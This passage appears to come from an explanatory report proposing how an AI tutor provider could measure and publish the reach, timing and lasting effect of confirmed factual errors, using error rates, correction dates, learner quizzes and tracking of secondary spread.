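For each confirmed error, a provider could publish how many people asked about the topic and how often the tutor gave the wrong answer. These two figures would replace L and e without revealing anyone's conversation. Even after deleting the conversations, the provider could estimate e by asking a saved copy of the old version the question many times.

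It could also publish four dates: when the error first appeared, when someone first reported it, when staff confirmed it, and when the patch took effect. These dates would show whether most of the delay came from finding errors or from fixing them. OpenStax does something similar for its books. Anyone can view all reported errors and see which ones the publisher is reviewing or has corrected, according to OpenStax's *What happens after I submit an errata request?*.

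To measure d, a provider could give a short quiz to learners who had received the wrong answer and to similar learners who had not. About 550 randomly chosen learners in the first group would be enough to estimate a belief rate of 85% to within three percentage points. Repeating the quiz with new samples a year later would let the provider estimate how quickly people stop believing the error, provided that nobody takes it twice, since the quiz itself should teach the right answer.

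Secondary spread is the hardest input to measure because it happens in classrooms and on websites that the provider can't see. The quiz could ask learners whether they had taught the topic to anyone or used the answer in a worksheet. If the provider told outside researchers exactly what the tutor had been saying and when it stopped saying it, they could count new web pages that contain the error, as researchers did with "vegetative electron microscopy".
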